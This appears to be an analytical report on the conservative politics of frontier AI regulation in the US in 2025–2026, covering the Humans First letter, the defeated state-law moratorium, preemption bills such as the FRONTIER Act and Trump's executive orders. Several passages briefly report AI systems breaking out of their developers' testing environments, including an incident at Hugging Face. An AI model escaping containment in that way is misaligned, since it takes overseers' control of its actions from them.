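The clearest conservative demand for frontier AI rules was a letter that Humans First sent to Trump in mid-May 2026. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) counts more than 60 signatories, while SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* mentions more than 50 besides Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. Around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, which means church leaders outnumbered political figures.

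Several other signatories work for organisations with a long interest in AI rules. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names Michael Toscano, whose survey for the Institute for Family Studies tested quotations from Hawley and the Pope, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI training. Another signatory was the Young People's Alliance, which describes itself as bipartisan. The letter therefore came from an alliance of conservatives and AI safety campaigners, though newspapers presented it as a revolt by Trump's supporters.

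The signatories asked Trump for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them. The approval requirement would create a licensing system, which goes well beyond a duty to publish safety plans and beyond the FRONTIER Act. Axios reported that even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval.

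An executive order would have appealed to the people who wrote the letter because it would have put Trump's name on frontier AI rules instead of Biden's. But the next president could have revoked it, which was also the main weakness of Biden's order. And without a new law from Congress, companies could have challenged the president's authority to make them seek approval.

The signatories compared AI to nuclear power and aviation, two industries in which Republicans already accept government safety checks. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes their warnings about risks to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and national defence. They argued that no private company should have "unilateral authority" to release a technology with such effects. They also accused "unelected elites" of experimenting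 on the public, but did not name any executive.

They were far more polite about Trump, describing mandatory approval as the kind of "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" he had already shown. Kremer took the same approach in an interview with AFP. She joked that a ham sandwich faces more regulation than AI, but blamed technology companies and their lobbyists, who she said had "built a moat around the White House". The evangelicals had gone further, telling Trump he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence", according to Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

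This flattery is meant to let Republican voters agree with Kremer without concluding that Trump is wrong, because in her account he hasn't heard their concerns. That should make identity vouching easier. But a president who gets no blame for a policy has little reason to change it. Her account also became harder to believe in September, when Trump himself called the warnings a hoax.

Daniel Schiff, who studies AI policy at Purdue University, doubted that the letter alone would change much. He thought the organisation behind it mattered more, because it had money, worked in the states, could talk to church groups and was testing its messages.

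### Two ways of talking to conservatives

Advocates had been trying conservative arguments since at least 2024. AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), spent months that year talking to Republican lawmakers and their staff, and described the results in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024). In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who describes himself as a conservative and a patriot, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. He published his speech as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025).

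Both saw too little conservative involvement in AI safety. Fewer than 2 percent of the alignment researchers and effective altruists in AE Studio's survey identified as conservative. (Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has funded much of the work on AI safety.) Miller complained that safety advocates were ignoring potential allies in the party that controlled the government.

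AE Studio tried to make the subject fit what Republicans already wanted. It presented alignment as conservative in the literal sense that it aims to preserve human civilisation and its values. Its staff first explained how little anyone understands about how AI models work internally, and how reliably models improve with more computing power. They then described security weaknesses at leading companies and China's theft of American technology. They turned to policy only after lawmakers had absorbed this. By AE Studio's account, lawmakers then began to suggest solutions themselves, such as more money for the government's AI safety institute.

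The company itself proposed a public and private research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. It argued that research could make AI both safer and more capable, so Republicans would not have to choose between safety and winning. It wanted "lightweight governance" and warned against restrictive rules.

Miller wanted to stop superintelligence altogether. He began by arguing that it would more likely than not cause human extinction if anyone built it, but said many people were "weirdly unconcerned" about that risk. So he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He said AI tutors would teach children Silicon Valley's values, permanent unemployment would leave every family dependent on welfare, artificial partners would replace spouses,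 and technologists would worship their creation as a "sand-god". He called for regulation, treaties and a campaign to stigmatise anyone trying to build superintelligence as evil.

They also answered the argument about China in opposite ways. AE Studio accepted the race and wanted America to lead in both capability and safety, since an American system that nobody could control would threaten the country as much as a Chinese one. Miller denied that there was anything to win. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off building the weapon whatever the other does. If superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, each side would be better off stopping, and neither would have a reason to cheat on a ban. But this works only if both governments are convinced, because one that thinks it can control the system, or that the danger is small, still has a reason to build it first.

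Neither approach has good evidence of success. AE Studio reported that lawmakers were surprised and alarmed, but did not say how many meetings it held or name anyone who changed a vote. It also stood to benefit, as it openly acknowledged, because it does the kind of research it asked the government to fund. Miller thought his talk had gone well because he got good questions and interviews with conservative media. About 1,200 people attended the conference, including administration staff, but nobody measured their opinions before and after.

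AE Studio wanted more "genuine conservatives" to explain the risks to lawmakers, and warned others against faking allegiance. This may be its most useful advice, and it fits the experiments, in which an argument could backfire when it didn't suit the person making it.

### Which risks survive the translation?

Conservative advocates have adapted concerns about AI in several ways, some of which stay closer to frontier risk than others.

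Joe Allen made the conservative case by comparing AI systems to immigrants in a September 2026 debate in Dallas about the future of the right. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, quotes him calling data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies", presumably a reference to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The comparison is crude, but it keeps the central point that AI systems have escaped the control of the people running them. Miller had used the same comparison a year earlier, when he accused the administration of guarding the country's physical borders while ignoring its digital ones.

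| Concern about AI | Conservative version | Rule it most naturally supports |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide alone what risks the public runs | "Unelected elites" experiment on Americans (the May letter) | Government approval before release |
| AI systems escape human control | "Algorithmic immigrants" break out (Allen) | Tests and security for frontier models |
| AI influences children | AI tutors teach secular and left-wing values (Miller) | Rules on products for children |
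| Automation removes jobs | Parents can no longer provide for their families (Miller) | Limits on replacing workers, or on AI's capabilities |
| People lose authority over important decisions | Human dignity requires people to remain in charge (religious groups) | Human review of important decisions |
| Some developers hope to surpass humanity | Superintelligence is a false god (Miller) | A ban on superintelligence |

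Biological weapons and cyberattacks fit easily into the conservative case because they are already national security issues. Loss of human control fits less easily. The evangelicals mentioned it, but the passages of the May letter that Axios and Gizmodo quote are about what AI systems could help someone do, or what could go wrong if companies deploy them recklessly. In the September letter to the Senate, by contrast, Steinhauser's group and its progressive partners wrote of "loss-of-control incidents" and of risks that were "plausibly existential". The audience may explain the difference, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which happened between the two letters.

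Arguments about human dignity have the broadest appeal on the right but are the least specific about what the law should require. The America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* cites Pope Leo XIV and insists that humans should always be "the deciders". Both a supporter of mandatory tests and an AI executive who opposes them could agree with that. Arguments about children and work are more specific, but legislators could address them without regulating frontier models. Advocates who recruit conservatives through these concerns gain critics of AI companies, but those critics may not support safety tests.

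### Would this only reverse the party label?

Miller published his talk on LessWrong, an online forum, where it annoyed some people who shared his fears. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, had expected to welcome an attempt to find common ground with conservatives, but found Miller "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the safety community. Miller had listed rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the people who want AI to replace God. Sotala said that conservatives who believed Miller would discount the people who had worked hardest on the technical and policy problems.

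Sotala also objected that Miller was making AI partisan in the other direction. Miller had written that stopping reckless AI development should not be a partisan issue, but then described AI as a project of atheist liberals in the Bay Area. A liberal who heard that AI would spread left-wing values might decide to support it. Sotala suggested telling conservatives that AI's effect on relationships was so worrying that even liberals were alarmed. This would use the surprise explanation in reverse, with liberals as the unexpected critics.

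Miller replied that he wanted to keep AI safety from belonging to either side by finding arguments that appeal about equally strongly to people with different values. He would talk to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and to liberals about the wealth gap between AI trillionaires and everyone else. He defended stigma as the main source of social power against the companies. When another critic objected to condemning everyone with a connection to AI, Miller largely agreed and limited his target to people trying to build superintelligence.

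His reply is more convincing for arguments that appeal to an audience's values than for arguments that attack its opponents. Advocates can tell conservatives that AI threatens marriage and liberals that it threatens equality, and someone who heard both arguments could accept both. But if they tell conservatives that AI is a liberal plot, liberals can hear that too. Newspapers covered the conference, and Miller posted the text on a forum whose readers mostly lean left.

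So far there is little sign of the reversal Sotala feared. Pew found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans in 2026, and Democratic support for rules remained high. But few Democrats will have heard of Miller's talk, so this is a weak test. If a Republican president or a large television network adopted his language, Democratic politicians might still react by defending the AI companies.

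### Does outside money make the support inauthentic?

Opponents also object that the conservative movement for AI rules is a front. In July 2026, Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* called Humans First's description of itself a lie. It relied on a Fox News Digital review of the group's incorporation records, which listed staff of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as its first employees. NBC News had earlier reported that the center lent Humans First its start-up money.

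The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, reports that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the funding organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor. It calls Kremer "window dressing" and treats the split into conservative and progressive groups as proof that one set of donors controls both.

The basic facts look sound. People from the AI safety field, not conservative volunteers, set up Humans First, so the word "grassroots" could mislead. But donors can amplify a view they didn't create. Bannon had been warning his audience about AI for more than a year before the May letter, and the evangelicals wrote to Trump before Humans First existed. Their letter appears on a Future of Life Institute website, though, so they also had some contact with the AI safety field. Most Republican voters also want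 more regulation of AI.

A better test is whether the group takes positions its original backers would not have chosen. Export controls are popular among AI safety advocates, so their inclusion in Humans First's October platform is little evidence either way. Its support for visa restrictions is more informative, because many of Trump's supporters want them and a San Francisco research nonprofit has no obvious reason to. Humans First also worked hard to oppose data centers, an issue only loosely connected to the risks from advanced models. Kremer and her conservative audience therefore seem to have influenced the agenda. A determined critic could answer that these positions are part of the disguise.

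Turnout at its protests is a more serious problem for Humans First, which calls itself a movement. The group had billed its July protests as huge, but Fox reported that five of them drew small crowds. A chapter of the Illinois Green Party organised one outside Chicago, and some protesters in California carried signs against immigration enforcement. Left-wing people may join a protest without controlling the group behind it, and conservatives who dislike data centers may stay at home. But the small crowds suggest that Humans First did not yet have the mobilised power that evangelical climate campaigners lacked.

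Public First Action faces a different suspicion because Anthropic, which builds frontier models itself, gave it $20 million. By the end of June 2026, the organisation said it had raised $80 million in total, with nothing more from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About three-quarters of the money therefore came from other donors, whose identities are not public, according to Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies.

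Transformer, a publication that covers AI safety closely, has also criticized this secrecy. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it does not name. Secrecy may protect conservative advocates, as it did in prison reform, but it also lets opponents suggest that the money comes from whichever donor their audience likes least.

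The critics have interests too. Townhall's article promotes the Innovation Council, an advocacy group committed to Trump's AI plan, and the donors to Leading the Future have investments that could lose value under strict rules. If money from an interested party makes a position inauthentic, neither side has much authentic support. It would be more useful to ask who would continue without the money. Hawley almost certainly would, since opposition to AI has become part of his political identity, and so would Bannon, but Humans First might not survive. Whether government testing is a good idea doesn't depend on who paid for the letter.

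### Should AI safety belong to both parties or to one?

Many advocates of AI rules believe the issue must stay nonpartisan for the rules to last. If one party opposed the rules on principle, every election would put them at risk. Biden's AI reporting requirement and the net neutrality rules both ended after the presidency changed hands, while the bipartisan First Step Act survived.

The Future of Life Institute tried to put neutrality into practice with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), stresses the diversity of the supporters. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the declaration, as did the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. It contains 34 principles, and its demands include labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives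 whose products cause serious harm, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The coalition is broad, but signing a declaration doesn't commit anyone to a vote. The evangelical climate statement of 2006 showed that a list of signatories may have little influence once opponents push back.

The case for relying on one committed party is that agreement between the parties tends to produce mild measures, such as the recommendations of the House task force, because each side can block whatever it dislikes. A party that regards AI safety as its own cause has a reason to spend time and political capital on it. The 2022 climate law passed this way, and although it later lost some of its provisions, its supporters could reasonably prefer that to having no law at all.

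Gun control shows what can happen when an issue becomes partisan. Until the late 1970s it was mainly about crime prevention. In 1977 members of the National Rifle Association shifted the organisation's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and the parties gradually took opposite sides. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have expanded background checks and allow courts to remove guns from dangerous people. Voters in both parties still agree on a few rules, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

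A similar split might do less harm to frontier AI rules, because a large state's rules can affect companies everywhere. A developer that must test a model for California will already have tested it when releasing it in Texas. The split would matter much more if Congress blocked state laws, since the party in power would then decide the rules for the whole country.

Much of the disagreement depends on when people expect the most dangerous AI systems to arrive. Suppose a committed party could pass mandatory tests within two years but would lose them four years later, while a bipartisan law would take eight years to pass and then last. Someone who expects those systems within five years should prefer the partisan law, while someone who expects them in 20 years should wait for the bipartisan one. People who fear imminent catastrophe therefore have the weakest reason to insist on political neutrality,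 although many of them do.

Humans First and Public First Action split their campaigns so that each side addresses its own party. Public First Action is tied to the Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, while Humans First sent its progressives to form their own group. People like a policy less when they see the other party supporting it, and the split avoids this problem. But it depends on audiences not minding that the two sides share their origins, and The Dossier wants them to object to this.

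Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks safety advocates have sought the wrong Republican allies. Writing before the midterm year, he urged them to make a deal with the "tech right" (the investors and officials around David Sacks) that would combine federal preemption with frontier safety rules. He argued that the tech right understands how AI works, whereas populists' support for safety rules is incidental to their other complaints. In his view, populists in power might slow useful applications of AI and restrict exports without making frontier models safer. He also warned that lawmakers can easily propose ambitious bills that have no chance of passing, and might act differently if they had to govern.

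Part of his forecast looks right. He expected populists to reverse the administration's policy of selling American AI technology abroad, and Humans First made export controls a prominent part of its platform. But the populists' interest in frontier safety has lasted longer than he implied it might. Hawley was still pressing for a vote on his testing bill in September 2026, after nearly a year of public argument about AI. The proposed deal also needs a partner in the White House, and Trump was calling the whole problem a hoax that month.

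Leicht also gives the best explanation of why conservative advocates might be useful. He noticed that Sacks attacked effective altruists more than he attacked populists, who were far more hostile to technology. Attacking safety advocates was politically safe because there were "no AI safety senators", while attacking people worried about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the party. If he is right, a few Republicans who care about frontier safety can make it politically riskier to dismiss the issue, even if they persuade no voters.

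### Democrats for light rules

The AI industry uses the same strategy against such rules. When the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it chose a leader from each party. Josh Vlasto had worked for Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York, and Zac Moffatt had been digital director of Mitt Romney's Republican presidential campaign, according to Fortune (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, the group gave $10 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, according to its filing, cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

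Leading the Future's message can appeal to both parties. Vlasto and Moffatt argue that the US needs rapid development and light regulation to compete with China and protect the economy, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But they also say they want a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities". A Democrat can use that language without seeming to adopt Marc Andreessen's views. Nancy Pelosi showed how valuable a Democrat's support could be when she opposed California's SB 1047, a year before Leading the Future existed.

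Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future hopes to imitate. Leicht doubts that the method will work for AI. Fairshake could frighten politicians because few of them or their voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so they lost nothing by giving in. But AI affects jobs, children and electricity bills, and a candidate may gain votes by complaining that the technology industry is paying for the attacks.

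Democratic advocates of light rules face the same suspicion about money as conservative advocates of strict ones, but they often have an easier task. They can stop a new federal safety law by keeping their party divided, without convincing the public of anything. On preemption, however, the industry needs Congress to act, and it can't get an ordinary bill past a Senate filibuster without votes from both parties.

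## Did conservative opposition to deregulation change AI policy?

The industry's allies first tried to avoid the filibuster by using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats in 2025, so supporters of preemption put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the bill containing most of Trump's domestic programme. Republican objections helped defeat the ban, and conservatives also helped write some protections for children. But they did not get the binding federal rule for frontier models requested in the May 2026 letter to Trump.

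### The ban in the budget bill

Few people noticed the ban until the House had passed the bill containing it, by 215 votes to 214, in May 2025. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. She called the ban a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no had she known. One more vote against the bill would have defeated it, although Republican leaders would probably have dropped the ban first.

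Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected for a different reason. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every two years and had just finished one in which it passed AI legislation to protect children. If Congress undid that work, Texas would have to wait two years to respond. Paxton, a former teacher and school counsellor, told Woolf that she wanted light regulation of AI in general but that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

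Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but said they could not support the ban because it took away their power to protect citizens. Their letter showed Republican senators how to oppose the ban without opposing the president.

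Forty state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also objected to the ban, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The Senate Commerce Committee lists both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among its opponents. Supporters included Marc Andreessen and the defence technology founders Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Joe Lonsdale of Palantir, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*.

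Ted Cruz had to rewrite the ban for the Senate because of the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. He made federal broadband money conditional on a state not regulating AI, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, accepted this. Accounting Today describes the fund at stake as $500 million, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording threatened a $42 billion programme.

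Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the most important Republican opponent of the ban. She feared it would block her state's ELVIS Act, which prohibits using AI to imitate musicians' voices without their consent. Shortly before the vote, she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, including laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. The exemptions covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could still have challenged the laws she wanted to keep.

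Steve Bannon and others then contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, Woolf reports, and she abandoned the deal. She joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

### What changed the result?

Republicans objected to the ban for several reasons, some more important than others. Governors and attorneys general could unite around states' rights, but almost every House Republican had voted for the ban despite that principle. Blackburn opposed Cruz's first version because of concerns about child safety and the music industry, but those concerns don't fully explain why she rejected the second, which Cruz said protected both children and artists.

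Bannon's pressure came after the compromise, so it may have decided the outcome. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the other Republican rebels. Together with the 47 Democrats and allied independents, they had 50 votes, one short of what an amendment needs. Blackburn would have been the 51st, though there may have been other rebels. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", according to Sentinel Colorado. If so, conservative activists helped defeat a compromise the president had approved.

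But Blackburn had other reasons to withdraw. She said there were "problems with the language", and the burden test is evidence of that. Parents whose children had died from online harms were also asking senators to remove the ban. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her warning that Big Tech might "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Nobody outside her office can say which call or letter led her to withdraw.

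Senate procedure helped both supporters and opponents of the ban. Reconciliation let Republicans attempt the ban without Democratic votes, but the Byrd Rule led Cruz to tie it to broadband money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because the ban put popular internet grants at risk. Reconciliation also ends in a "vote-a-rama", a long session in which senators can force votes on a series of amendments, so party leaders could not prevent a vote on Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment.

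Frontier safety played little part in the fight. No state yet had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the Republicans who saved state regulation were mostly concerned with protecting children, musicians and the powers of governors. But Democratic-led states soon used the authority they had kept to pass frontier safety laws. Gavin Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 three months later, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. California might have passed its law even if Cruz's version had been enacted, because that version applied only to states that took the federal money, but the state would have had to give up that money.

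### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Most of the senators who voted to remove the ban had not campaigned against it. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the ban was going to lose, and voting to keep it would have gained a senator nothing and given opponents material for an advertisement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Cruz backed the amendment to remove it, admitting that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

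The same senators might have passed a five-year ban a few hours earlier. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, reports that the compromise had momentum until Blackburn withdrew, and Cruz claimed it could have "passed easily". Cruz had an interest in saying so, but if he was even roughly right, Blackburn's withdrawal changed the outcome from a five-year ban to a nearly unanimous vote for no ban.

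Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others, although 17 of the ban's opponents were Republican governors. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the ban was back under discussion and Republicans were "openly split". Republican leaders in Congress had tried again within five months, so it is unlikely that 52 of their 53 senators had rejected the idea on principle.

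### The later attempts

In November, Trump and House Republican leaders wanted to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which members of both parties are reluctant to oppose. Democrats objected, as did Republicans such as Greene, and in early December the leaders gave up. The attempt never reached a recorded vote, so it's harder than in July to tell how much each group contributed to its defeat. Conservatives had less power to stop it alone, because a defence bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate.

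Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so this one relied partly on lawsuits against them. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. White House advisers were told to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). By June, Broadband Breakfast considered the administration's campaign stalled.

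Trump's order told officials to leave state child-safety laws out of the preemption they recommended. The House ban had no specific exception for these laws, and the change probably reflects the summer's fight. The framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 kept the exemption. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but also to give parents more control over children's use of it and to protect people from unauthorised digital copies of themselves. It opposed any new federal body to regulate AI.

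Blackburn published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that month. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. It also includes two bipartisan bills she had long wanted, one to protect children online and one to let people sue over AI copies of their voice or likeness, and would require audits of high-risk AI systems for political discrimination. She had never opposed preemption itself. In July 2025 she had said Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed federal protections, and her draft set out those protections.

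The most detailed proposal came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate how the models are used. In return, AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans for their most powerful models and hire licensed auditors to check compliance every six months. Each violation could have cost a company $1 million a day. The limit on states and the audit requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

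In 13 months, supporters of preemption went from a ten-year ban with no federal safety rules to a three-year limit on one kind of state law, with audits attached. This was partly because the budget route had failed, so Trahan could ask for safety rules in exchange for Democratic votes. Whether or not they meant to, the Republicans who defeated the ban in 2025 therefore strengthened the position of Democrats who wanted frontier rules.

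Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer groups and House Democrats attacked the draft's limits on states. Industry groups also objected to the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies.

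Obernolte and Trahan split the package. Eleven bills, mostly on subjects like research and education, cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that innovation and guardrails "are not opposites" and justified her support by citing an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

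Safety campaigners had serious objections to the new bill. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson pointed out that the limits on state laws would take effect at once, while the market for independent auditors would take years to develop. The limits would no longer expire. Although the government could halt a release, each company would first decide whether the benefits of a dangerous model outweighed its risks.

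None of the package had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. On 16 September, 107 Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte and Trahan still issued a joint statement as the bill's authors on 1 October, according to *Press Releases* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office). After the midterms, Trahan's changes to the bill put that partnership in doubt.

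### The order Trump dropped and the one he signed

On 21 May 2026, three days after Axios published the conservative letter, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on powerful AI models. Unlike the letter, the draft order would only have invited companies to show the government their models before release.

*AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), describes how the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies. Trump told reporters he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China.

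The draft already included a clause stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but opponents could still reasonably worry about delay. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that the government would have had up to 90 days with a model, while some companies preferred about 14. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that the government's testing centre might not have enough staff, and that officials could favour some companies when choosing who got early access. They considered these drawbacks acceptable because, without an agreed process, the government would still seek access to models through private arrangements with no stable rules, and would probably overreact after a serious attack.

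On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and kept the clause on licensing. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based only on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, although conservatives had also warned about biosecurity and elections in their letter. Most of the order's firm deadlines apply to government agencies, which must strengthen their computer systems and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

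It's hard to credit the letter with this order. The White House had postponed the signing several times before 21 May, which suggests that the draft predated the letter. Officials were reacting to the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned bank executives about in April, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Trump cancelled the ceremony after receiving the letter and then signed something weaker, which counts against any argument that the letter's demands helped by making a voluntary review look moderate.

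A lack of support for testing among Republican voters doesn't explain the outcome either. Fortune (2026) reported that the day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for testing rules, released a poll in which 87 percent of Republican voters even wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

The administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI companies, like those through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

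On 29 September, two weeks after he called AI fears a hoax, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

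| | Letter of May 2026 | Draft dropped on 21 May | Order of 2 June | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on models | Mandatory government testing | Voluntary government access for up to 90 days | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
| Government approval | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| If a company refuses | It may not deploy the model | No penalty | No penalty | No legal penalty |

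Outside auditors could make companies more careful, and a company that publicly broke its promise would suffer some embarrassment. But the letter's signatories had objected to private companies having the final say over release, and companies still have it under both the order and the accord.

### What Republican states passed

Utah came the closest of three prominent Republican states to passing a frontier AI law. In early 2026, a state House committee approved Doug Fiefia's H.B. 286, which covered safety plans, incident reports and child protection. The White House then sent the state Senate a memo opposing the bill, and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it. A year earlier, Utah had passed a narrower law that requires mental health chatbots to tell users they are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data.

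In late 2024, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, proposed an ambitious bill to put duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people, much as Colorado had done. The bill had little to do with frontier models. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 mostly forbids intentional misuse, such as developing an AI system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, discriminating unlawfully or producing sexual images of children. These prohibitions don't cover a developer who carelessly releases a dangerous model.

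In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis asked for an "AI bill of rights". The resulting bill, S.B. 482, dealt with parents' control over children's use of companion chatbots and with the use of people's likenesses, among other things. The state Senate passed it in March 2026, but the House did not pass it before the regular session ended. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democratic opposition can't explain the result.

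Governors and legislators in these states were often willing to defend their right to regulate AI against Washington, but they seldom used it to regulate frontier models. One reason is that most frontier developers are in California, so a Florida legislator represents many parents but few people who work on AI safety. The White House also treated child-safety laws differently from laws on frontier models. Its December order exempted child-safety laws, but the White House still opposed Fiefia's bill, which included protections for children.

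### Where the parties can agree

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were the only initial sponsors of their September 2025 AI bill on Energy Department tests. When they introduced the GUARD Act in October, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and the Democrats Mark Warner and Chris Murphy joined them from the start. That bill would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot companies verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

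The GUARD Act had five sponsors and the testing bill had two. The difference is small and may partly reflect how hard Hawley and Blumenthal looked for partners, but there are good reasons to expect the GUARD Act to attract more support. In September, Matthew and Maria Raine had told Congress about their 16-year-old son, who died by suicide after using an AI chatbot that they say encouraged him. A senator can explain a bill about such cases in one sentence, whereas the testing bill concerns disasters that haven't happened. The GUARD Act also leaves companies free to build whatever models they like for adults.

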